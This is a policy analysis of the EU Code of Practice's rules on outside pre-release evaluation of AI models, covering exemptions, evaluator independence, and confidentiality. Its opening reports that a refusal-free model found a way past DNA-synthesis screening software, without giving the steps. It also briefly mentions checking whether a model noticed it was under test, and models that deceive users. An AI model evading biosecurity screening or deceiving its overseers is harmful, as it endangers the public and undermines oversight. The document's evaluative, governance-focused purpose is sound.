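Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model can design genetic sequences that get past such software.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version intended for launch refused the task in this test outright. An evaluator with only the ordinary interface would have learned that the safeguards stopped those particular prompts, but not whether the model had the skill.

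In the earlier test of GPT-5.5, SecureBio had partial access: OpenAI had switched off the external content filters but left the model's trained refusals in place. The model fully or partly refused 23 per cent of attempts at the screening task. In a separate protein-design exercise, it refused so often on most steps that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions. Refusals affected the knowledge tests far less, and the model refused none of the questions on practical virology. Refusals therefore weakened the evidence most on multi-step tasks, which are closer to what an attacker would need.

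For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals. On the large majority of attempts, this version found a known method of evading one commercial screening program, and it set a new high score on the task. SecureBio noted that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice. The safeguards blocked the model on this task, but after its limited release SecureBio found that the safeguarded version refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90 per cent. A developer can act on these findings, for instance by strengthening the safeguards before a wider release.

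Most of this gain came from the helpful-only version, which belongs to AL1. The rest of the Appendix 3.4 package could answer further questions:

- The chain-of-thought might show whether the model worked the method out or remembered it, and whether it noticed that it was in a test.
- Fine-tuning on biology papers would give a better idea of how far a determined attacker could push the model.
- Information about the training data could reveal whether the developer had tried to remove material on screening.
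- OpenAI's past results would show whether its own team had found the same weakness.
- With four weeks and a larger computing budget, evaluators could try other screening programs and measure how often each attempt succeeds.

Even with the full package, evaluators could not prove that a model is safe. They can show that it has a dangerous skill, but if they find none, a better method might still have found one.

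### What the AI Office must receive

The AI Office learns about these arrangements mainly from the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must describe the access and other resources it gave both to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators, so the AI Office can compare the two. If the signatory's staff could use the model's gradients for two months while outside evaluators had only a chat interface for a week, the signatory would have difficulty arguing that the outside evaluators' access was adequate. The signatory can also arrange for the evaluators to send their part of this information directly to the AI Office.

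The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For outside tests, the developer would need the evaluators' permission to keep those samples, or would have to ask the evaluators for them.

Measure 7.4 also requires the signatory to provide any available reports by the evaluators and to explain, using the Code's qualification criteria, why it chose them. If no outside evaluator took part, the signatory must show that one of the exemptions applied. The measure doesn't require evaluators to write a report, and they keep control over the publication of their findings. Existing confidentiality obligations still apply.

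Confidentiality can limit what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI did not use this right to change the conclusions, but METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The AI Office has access to more information than the public because it receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires.

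Measure 7.2 requires developers to explain how outside evaluators' input informed the release decision. A developer that released a model against its evaluators' advice would have to describe the evaluators' part in the decision and justify in detail why it considered the risk acceptable.

The report is normally due by the day of release. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead, but it can leave out the evaluators' reports and the description of their access. The AI Office may therefore not find out what access the evaluators had until three weeks after release.

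## When may a developer release a model without outside evaluation?

Appendix 3.5 of the Code exempts a developer from outside evaluation before release in two cases: when the model is similarly safe or safer, and when the developer's search for outside evaluators has failed. Both exemptions apply to each risk separately, so a model can be exempt for cyberattacks and still need outside testers for biological weapons. The developer must run its own evaluations and write a Model Report either way.

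### What counts as similarly safe

The first exemption rests on a comparison with a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1, a model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. A later model qualifies if it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
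- The developer has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model from before July 2025 can be a reference even if it has never had an outside evaluation or an assessment under the Code. This matters less over time, because fewer new models score as low as the models of early 2025.

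The new model must then meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2. First, after identifying the risks, the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick, mostly automated tests) must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, for instance in their tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

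The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which should rule out tests so easy that both models score close to 100 per cent. The Code doesn't specify which benchmarks are "relevant". *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs, adds a requirement for benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The official text, which prevails, doesn't include this requirement. A developer could therefore argue that biology benchmarks alone are enough for biological risk, although a large gain in general reasoning might also help an attacker.

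Finally, the developer must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin.

### Three invented models

Suppose a developer has a reference model for biological risk and wants to release three other models. It tests all four on three benchmarks of 400 questions each. The scores below are invented.

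| Benchmark (per cent correct) | Reference | Small sibling | Biology specialist | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen knowledge | 62 | 55 | 54 | 62 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 48 | 41 | 40 | 50 |
| Sequence design | 31 | 24 | 45 | 31 |
| Average | 47 | 40 | 46.3 | 47.7 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails | Depends on "minor increases" |

The small sibling scores seven points lower than the reference model on every benchmark, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. It qualifies for the exemption if its safeguards are also as strong as the reference model's and nothing else about it raises the risk. If the developer offered the reference model only through an API but published the sibling's weights, the exemption would probably not apply, because anyone could remove the sibling's safeguards.

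The biology specialist has a lower average score than the reference model but scores 14 points higher on sequence design. Every score must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, so its weaker results elsewhere don't compensate. A 14-point gain is also hard to call minor.

The updated version scores two points higher on laboratory troubleshooting, so the developer has to decide whether two points could matter. With 400 questions, the two-point gain is itself uncertain. Treating the two scores as independent, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gain is

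$$2 + 1.645 \times 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 7.8 \text{ points.}$$

A cautious developer would therefore ask whether a gain of almost eight points would materially increase the risk. If it might, the developer can run more questions (1,600 would reduce that figure to about 4.9), compare the models question by question, or bring in outside evaluators. A less cautious developer could call two points minor and do nothing further. The safety margin supports the cautious reading, but the Code doesn't prescribe this or any other calculation.

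### Chains of comparisons, and a reference model that fails

Small increases could add up if each exempt model became the reference for the next. Five releases that each gained two points would take the troubleshooting score from 48 to 58 without any outside evaluation.

The Code doesn't address such chains directly. Its wording suggests that an exempt model can't be a reference, because a reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2.2 describes exempt models as still having parts of that assessment to complete. A developer could reply that an assessment is complete without the parts from which the model is exempt. The AI Office should settle this, since only the first reading closes the loophole.

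A reference model can also lose its status, for instance when an incident shows that its risks were higher than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete everything those models had skipped, including outside evaluation. The exempt models can stay on sale during that time, unless the same incident gives the developer reason to doubt that the risks of the exempt models themselves are acceptable, in which case it must act on those doubts without waiting for the six months to end. Six months is long enough that the developer may replace an exempt model before the deadline.

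### Why the Code has this exemption

The exemption mainly spares developers from repeating work across a family of models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, he expects it to have "very few specific things to do" for those two.

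This goes somewhat further than the text by Samwald and colleagues. The Code explicitly exempts the developer of a similarly safe model from outside evaluation, providing post-market access, updating the Model Report every six months and publishing a summary. No clause exempts the developer from running its own evaluations, although the general principle of proportionality may justify doing less. The AI Office must also have the Opus report before Opus can serve as a reference, so the order of release matters.

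METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, allows a developer to reduce outside evaluation only for the risks where it has established similarity. The developer must assess the other risks in full. It also keeps watching for unexpected behaviour and records the evidence for each decision. METR does not present the template as its own view of what is safe enough.

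A developer may also not need an exemption when it updates a model that outside evaluators have already tested, because the earlier evaluation can cover the new version if little has changed.

### A search that finds nobody

The second exemption applies when a developer fails to appoint qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts", such as the 20-day public call, and promptly notifying those it has identified. It can then release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

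Suppose a developer considers biological risk acceptable if its model scores below 70 on some test. The model scores 62, and the developer normally adds a margin of 5, which gives 67. Without outside evaluators, the developer might double the margin. The total would be 72, and it would have to add safeguards before release. If it added only two points to the margin, the total would be 69 and it could release the model. Both choices take the uncertainty into account, and the Code sets no minimum.

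A developer could obtain the exemption quite easily by offering unattractive terms, such as a very low fee or wide developer control over publication, or by opening its call when the good evaluators are already busy. The exemption depends on whether the developer appointed anyone and how it searched, with no express test of whether the offer was reasonable. Appendix 3.5 also has no rule on fees.

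Other parts of the Code limit this tactic. Offering evaluators a week with a chat interface would fall short of Appendix 3.4. The search must be early, so a developer can't open a call a month before a fixed launch date and leave no time for testing. Signatories also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a sham search would be hard to defend. A stingy offer is harder to challenge, because the developer can say that it misjudged the market.

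A developer's claim that it could not find an outside evaluator is more believable for some risks than for others. Developers already know organisations that test models for help with pathogens, such as SecureBio, so the claim would be hard to believe for biology. It is more believable for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The same document calls OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing before it. If developers are still working out how to test for manipulation, probably few outsiders have a record of doing it.

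### Does the timetable leave room for a search?

A search of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length, which the Code gives as an example, takes eight weeks without public holidays. Developers often release models less than eight weeks apart. In the first months after the Code appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about four weeks later. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, exactly eight weeks apart.

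These intervals don't show that outside evaluation is impractical, because companies develop models in parallel and a large model takes months to train. The developer can search for evaluators during training, while evaluators prepare their tests and agree on confidentiality terms. The Code doesn't prohibit a developer from keeping a standing group of evaluators or using one call for evaluators to cover several models. If the search is finished early, only the evaluation has to fit near the end of development.

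A short release cycle is therefore a weak excuse for a failed search, though it does put more pressure on the evaluation itself.

### What the AI Office and the public can see

A developer that uses the similarly-safe exemption must justify in its Model Report how both models meet the criteria of Appendix 2. Under either exemption, Measure 7.4 also requires a justification if no outside evaluator took part.

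The wording of Measure 7.4 leaves a gap when a developer finds outside evaluators for some risks but not others. Suppose an outside team tests a model for biological risk, but the developer can't find evaluators to test for cyberattack and manipulation risks. Because an outside evaluator has taken part, the measure, read literally, requires the developer to explain why it chose that team but not why its other searches failed. The AI Office can still ask about those searches, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions and show on request that they followed the Code.

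The measure also doesn't specify what a justification should contain. To assess a developer's failed search for evaluators, the AI Office would need at least the text and dates of the call, the fee and access on offer, the list of evaluators the developer contacted, and the reasons each one declined or was unsuitable. A developer could send much less. If it files an interim report first, it can also send the justification after the release.

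Someone must then check these claims. A benchmark comparison is easy to file, but it takes specialists to judge whether the developer chose the right benchmarks. In a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also wanted it to recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading experts directly and pays them far more than is usual in government.

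CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code expects developers to publish summaries only under limited conditions. They need not publish one for a similarly safe model, so they can use the exemption without leaving a public record. Even when no outside evaluation has been published, one may have taken place under confidentiality terms.

This makes it hard to establish how often signatories used the exemptions in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI cites Appendix 2.2, but only as a reason not to update a Model Report after six months. Its framework says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators, which is looser than the Code's default. However, the document is only a public summary of OpenAI's full Framework, and it doesn't show that the company has released a model under either exemption.

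### Support for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps have no separate exemption, but they may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them arrange outside evaluation. Under EU law, SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and small mid-caps have fewer than 750, and both must also meet financial limits.

The Code doesn't say whether support means money, computing power or an introduction to evaluators, and the AI Office doesn't have to provide any. Small developers may also give less detail in their Model Reports where their size requires it, so their account of a failed search for evaluators could be brief.

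Few companies are likely to need the offer. The European Commission lists several small firms among the Code's signatories, but the chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, and training a model large enough to be covered is expensive. The support could still matter a good deal to a small company that qualifies. Soder and Oueslati note that large developers can hire specialists in cybersecurity or disinformation, while small ones depend much more on outside experts.

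### Are the exemptions justified?

The best argument for the similarly-safe exemption is that good evaluators are scarce. A family of three models with four risks each would need 12 outside evaluations, which at 20 business days each would take evaluation teams 240 business days. Exempting the two smaller models cuts this to 80 and leaves more time for the model most likely to be dangerous. The Act also requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, and a second month of testing on a weaker model from the same family would probably reveal little.

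Cost is a weaker argument for releasing a model without outside evaluation. Soder and Oueslati say the cost is minimal for large developers that spend millions or even billions on training. The engineers who support evaluators are also busy in the weeks before a launch, but a developer can plan for that.

The main objection is that the developer decides whether its own model is exempt, using evidence that may miss the relevant danger. The Code relies on quick benchmarks and the absence of *known* differences. Two models can have equal scores even if one is more likely to deceive its users, and a developer that hasn't looked for that tendency won't know about it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) overstates this standard when it summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe".

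This objection is much weaker when outsiders have tested the reference model and the new one is a smaller model from the same family, with the same training and safeguards. It is strongest when the reference model predates the Code or was itself released after a failed search for outside evaluators, because outsiders may then have tested neither model. Requiring an outside evaluation of every reference model would resolve most of the objection and would mean one evaluation per model family.

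The failed-search exemption is harder to defend in its current form. Some version of it is necessary, since a developer can't appoint evaluators who don't exist, and without it a shortage of specialists in one field could block a release indefinitely. But it weakens the incentive to end the shortage. Soder and Oueslati expected that a firm requirement would expand the supply of evaluators and lower prices. Currently, a developer that finds nobody because its offer was poor can be exempt just like one that made a good offer. If developers had to publish the terms of their calls, evaluators could say publicly whether they would have accepted them.

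## Who counts as an independent and qualified evaluator?

Under the Code, an outside evaluator must be qualified for the risk it tests and independent of the developer. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications but covers independence in one sentence of its glossary. The developer decides whether the evaluators it hires meet both requirements, although the AI Office has started work on a system for scoring evaluators.

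### Qualifications

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk", along with skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential information they need. Because the expertise must match the risk being evaluated, a team qualified to test a model for cyberattack risks may not be qualified to test it for biological weapons risks.

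The appendix doesn't say how much expertise is significant. Appendix 3.4 lists three indicative qualifications, joined by "or":

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with transferable knowledge.

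Evaluators who don't qualify alone could qualify together, because Appendix 3.4 expects a team to combine technical and domain knowledge. For example, a virologist with a doctorate who has never tested an AI model could qualify to test for biological risk alongside a machine-learning group that has a respected test for cyberattack skills. Alone, the virologist lacks the evaluation experience that Appendix 3.5 requires, and the group knows too little about viruses.

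The list favours people who publish, though much evaluation work is confidential. "Equivalent" experience could include such work, but a developer may have no way to check it. The AI Office is still looking for a solution. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for a workshop on embedded evaluation, asks how evaluators' non-public work could count towards their track record.

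### What independence means

Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be otherwise free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set of items. On a literal reading, an evaluator without a conflict-of-interest policy therefore isn't independent, even if it has no conflicts.

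Management dependence is fairly easy to recognise, for instance when a developer appoints the evaluator's directors. Operational dependence is harder, because anyone who tests an unreleased model depends on the developer for access to it. If that counted, no such evaluator could qualify, so the term must mean dependence beyond the access and support that the Code requires, for instance when an evaluator has no staff or computers of its own.

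The definition allows an evaluator to accept money from the developer but not to depend on that money. The AI Act's scientific panel has a stricter rule. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, a panel member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during the term of office. The Code could hardly adopt this rule, because even an unpaid evaluator normally signs a contract with the developer about access and confidentiality.

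### Fees, credits and donations

The Code doesn't specify when payment becomes financial dependence. The obvious measure is the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the developer. A €200,000 fee is 5 per cent of income for an organisation that takes in €4 million a year, and 40 per cent for a specialist that takes in €500,000. The larger organisation could survive losing the client, but the specialist might have to close.

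EU law on company audits offers a possible benchmark. An auditor that earns more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. If 15 per cent were a hard limit for evaluators, a new evaluator would exceed it with its first client. Few evaluators could live on fees, because they would need at least seven clients ($1/0.15 \approx 6.7$) and the safety chapter may not bind many more companies than that.

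Evaluators funded by donations can avoid charging AI companies fees, but the donations may still come from the AI industry. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

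On a literal reading, donations from Anthropic employees don't make Transluce dependent on Anthropic, because the definition covers the company, its subsidiaries and its associates, but not employees who give their own money. Still, many of these donors probably own Anthropic stock, so they may lose money if an evaluation goes badly. One donor who supplies a third of an evaluator's budget can also put pressure on it more easily than a hundred who each give a little. A rule based on fees alone would miss this influence. Transluce publishes its funding shares each year, which is more than the Code explicitly requires.

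Free model credits shouldn't make an evaluator count as dependent on the developer if the evaluator uses them for the test itself. Otherwise, a developer would disqualify its evaluators by giving them the resources the Code requires. Credits that an evaluator can spend on other research are closer to income. Transluce accepts credits for evaluations and for related research, and says it will disclose them.

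### Investors, former staff and repeat contracts

An investor that owns part of both a developer and an evaluator may lose money if the evaluator's findings delay a release. The Code's definition probably does not cover this. It mentions the developer's "associates" without defining them, but in company accounts an associate is usually a business over which the company has significant influence. An investment fund with shares in both firms is not an associate of the developer in that sense.

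The definition also doesn't cover an evaluator's ties to the developer's competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire may have a reason to judge OpenAI too harshly. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under the Code, the stake would matter more directly if Goodfire evaluated Anthropic's models.

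Bak-Coleman mainly criticizes AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team for a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He also found that a METR report covering OpenAI credited a former OpenAI employee, but that the report's checklist did not mention this person's recent employment.

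These cases show gaps in the checklist, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a finding. METR disclosed the job talks itself. The job talks are more worrying than the other case because a person who hopes to be hired has something to gain from a mild report, while a former employee may have left on bad terms or sold all their shares.

Other fields set time limits on which past ties count as conflicts of interest. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked or consulted for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the past 48 months.

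| | Current payment from the company | Past employment | Ties to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Allowed, short of dependence | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| AEF-1 | Allowed, short of financial control | The checklist doesn't ask | Disclosure of shareholdings and current jobs |
| AI Act scientific panel | Not allowed under a contract | Not part of the quoted rule | The rule covers all providers of these models |
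| European Medicines Agency | Restricted | Restricted for three years | The rule covers the whole industry |

A three-year limit would restrict people who have worked at a developer, and they are among those who best understand how to test a frontier model. The limit would do less harm if it applied only to individuals, because an evaluator could then keep a former OpenAI employee on staff and assign that person to other companies' models.

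Repeat contracts create a similar problem even when each one is small. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason not to annoy the developer. So does an unpaid evaluator whose reputation or donor support depends on early access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem. A fixed-price contract that covers several models, and that the developer can't cancel because of the findings, would weaken the incentive. Rotating evaluators would weaken it further, but each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. The AI Office's November call lists rotation of individual evaluators and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards for embedded evaluation.

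Some arrangements should clearly disqualify an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, says evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator paid a bonus for a favourable result would also fail to meet the Code's definition, because the bonus gives the developer a means of control over the conclusions. The Code is less clear about other business with the developer. A consultancy that earns €50,000 from a safety test and €5 million from selling software to the same developer has an obvious conflict, but if its total income is €500 million, it hardly depends on the developer.

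### The AI Office's proposed scoring system

The AI Office began to work on these questions in public with the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June. The call invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualification standards that evaluators should meet when developers engage them under the Code. Applicants had until 21 June to apply and needed experience with high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing on AI governance, or both. Relevant experience included uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The workshop did not cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for experts whom the Commission appoints to run its own evaluations.

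The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October with a written report on the workshop, describes the aim as developing and communicating at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators. The system has two sets of criteria:

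- **Qualification.** Evaluators should have domain expertise and the evaluation skills that systemic risk assessment requires.
- **Independence.** Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

"Influence" is broader than the glossary's "dependence". A fee worth 5 per cent of an evaluator's income could influence its work without making the evaluator dependent. If the AI Office chose "influence" deliberately, its standard is stricter than the Code's definition, but the word may just be a loose summary.

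The participants' feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in the written report. It describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

Financial ties are a matter of degree, so scoring suits that aspect of independence. But scoring could weaken the Code if points for expertise made up for a lack of independence. Suppose an excellent biology team gets 60 per cent of its income from the developer, and a good team gets none. A single total might rank the excellent team higher, even though it may not count as independent under the Code. Requiring a minimum score on each set of criteria would prevent this.

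The legal weight of such scores is uncertain. Signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but a workshop report of provisional views is probably not such guidance. Even so, a developer that hires an evaluator with an obviously low score should expect questions from the AI Office, which judges its compliance. The European Commission also connects the scoring to the AI Office's task of checking compliance with the Act itself, so an evaluator's score could matter to a company that never signed the Code but relies on an outside evaluation.

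### Who decides

For now, the developer chooses its evaluators before release, and the explanation in its Model Report has to cover only "the qualification criteria". In Appendix 3.5, those criteria are expertise, information security and confidentiality. Independence is a separate requirement, so on a literal reading the developer doesn't have to explain why it considers the evaluator independent. The AI Office can ask for that explanation, but it would be sensible for developers to include it anyway. A useful explanation would give the fee, its share of the evaluator's income, any investors the two share, and any staff who have recently moved or plan to move between them.

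The developer also writes the criteria for post-market access. Those evaluators must still be independent, but Measure 3.5 doesn't repeat the words "adequately qualified".

Even if every evaluator is honest and competent, the developer's power to choose can bias the results. Evaluators differ in how hard they test a model and in what they count as dangerous. A developer that has read their earlier reports can hire the most lenient one. Nobody needs to pay for a favourable answer, and checks on each evaluator's independence would not reveal the bias.

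### The Network of Evaluators

The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, but membership does not authorise anyone to evaluate models under the Code. Its members are the individuals and organisations that took part in a workshop on 13 December 2024 or 28 April 2025 and agreed to join. The European Commission says that the network brings together research institutions, industry and governing bodies, and that it was then refining methods for evaluating general-purpose models in line with the Act and the Code.

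BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* reports that applicants to the December workshop had to be registered organisations or university-affiliated groups with proven experience. They submitted abstracts of published work, and the AI Office planned to review these for technical quality and relevance. It allowed three days between the deadline and the invitations, enough time to sort abstracts but not to check an organisation's finances or security.

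Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Network peer-reviewed outside evaluations at the April workshop to inform secondary legislation. He notes that such reviews might add to developers' worries about confidentiality. The Commission said then that it planned no more workshops, but it later held the one on qualifications. Network members who applied for that workshop only had to state their membership and show that they had worked on the topic.

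Peer review by another team could help identify evaluations whose tests were too easy, a problem that rules on evaluators' finances don't solve.

### Proposals for accreditation

No public body accredits evaluators for the Code. The drafters did not take up the idea of public accreditation, but the AI Office has since raised a narrower version. In its November call, the Office asks what role public qualification tiers could play for embedded evaluators and who could grade them, naming itself as an example.

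Accreditation would save each developer from having to check evaluators itself. It would also make it harder for a developer to hire a weak evaluator, or to reject a strict one as unqualified. A small evaluator could show its accreditation instead of relying on a well-known name. But an accreditor needs stable criteria, and methods for testing frontier models change quickly. For example, a list of approved evaluators based on publications from 2025 could exclude the people who understand models released in 2027.

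Possible starting points for such criteria already exist. One is AEF-1, though evaluators complete the checklist themselves. Another is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members. Since the EU is one of them, the AI Office could draw on this guidance rather than create a European standard from scratch.

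Accreditation alone wouldn't change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole for funding. The arrangement would be more convincing if someone outside the industry also assigned evaluators to models, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one.

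The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed third-party assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, an accredited evaluator's approval could give a developer a defence after an accident, even if the test missed the danger that caused it.

### Would strict criteria leave enough evaluators?

Nobody has published a count of evaluators who meet the Code's tests. More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's December 2024 workshop, according to the European Commission, but that group was broad. The 20 organisations selected for a workshop in 2026 had to show more relevant experience, but the number of places at a workshop doesn't measure the size of the market. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members,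 that many of them share funders, and that staff move between them and the industry. Strict rules on donors or former employees could therefore exclude several of them.

If ten developers each released two models a year that needed outside evaluation for all four of the Code's specified risks, they would need 80 evaluations. At 20 business days each, these would take 1,600 team-days, or roughly seven to eight teams working all year. About 20 organisations could handle that workload between them. However, not every team can test for every risk, and several developers may want the same biology team in the same month. Losing two evaluators would matter little unless they were the only two that could test for nuclear risk.

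Strict criteria also make it easier for a developer to qualify for the exemption for a failed search, because fewer evaluators meet them. An evaluation by a team with some financial ties to the developer is usually better than no outside evaluation, if the AI Office knows about the ties and can discount the result.

The AI Office could exclude evaluators for a short list of serious conflicts, such as ownership by the developer, payment that depends on the findings, and job talks with the developer during the evaluation. For lesser ties, it could require disclosure and a safeguard, such as a second evaluator or a rule that keeps the developer's former employees off the team. It could lower the acceptable share of income from one developer as more evaluators enter the market. Some eligible evaluators would not be fully independent for several years, but developers would find it harder to justify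 failing to find an evaluator.

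## What security and confidentiality conditions may a developer set?

A developer may reject an evaluator that can't protect confidential information. Appendix 3.5 of the Code lists information security and confidentiality among an evaluator's qualifications, along with expertise. Appendices 3.4 and 4.4 add conditions for people who have access to a model's internals.

| Condition | Place in the Code | Limit |
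|---|---|---|
| Internal and external information security protocols | Appendix 3.5 | They must be "appropriate" |
| Agreement to protect commercially confidential information | Appendix 3.5 | Only if the evaluator needs such information |
| Security measures for deeper access to the model | Appendix 3.4, point 1 | The developer implements them, and they must be "appropriate" |
| Background checks | Appendix 4.4, point 1 | Only for people who could reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them |

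Samwald and colleagues mention neither insurance nor security certificates for evaluators.

Before a model is released, nearly every evaluator needs some confidential information, because the model's existence is itself a secret. METR (2026), describing its practice in February, limits knowledge of an unreleased model's capabilities, test dates and developer to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by an animal codename. The words "if they need access" therefore mainly limit how much a confidentiality agreement can cover. A chemist who only sends prompts doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, and a promise not to discuss training methods could stop the chemist from sharing facts learned elsewhere.

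Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators access "without prejudice to" the clause on background checks, so a developer can insist on a check even if it delays the evaluation. The clause covers employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to the weights. An evaluator who only sends prompts does not have this access. Fine-tuning is less clear because it changes a copy of the weights, but an evaluator who only supplies training examples to the developer's software does not access the weights directly. The clause's term "unreleased" seems to mean that nobody can download the weights, so the clause also covers models already on sale through an API.

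The Code doesn't specify how thorough a background check should be. EU data protection law sets one limit by restricting what private companies may do with criminal records. Measure 6.2 also lets a developer replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the developer could accept a check the evaluator's university has already done.

### The developers' security case

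A developer can't recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can strip out the safeguards and run the model unsupervised. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines the attackers it must keep out, including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The signatory must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights. A university group with its own copy would need to withstand the same attackers, and few such groups could.

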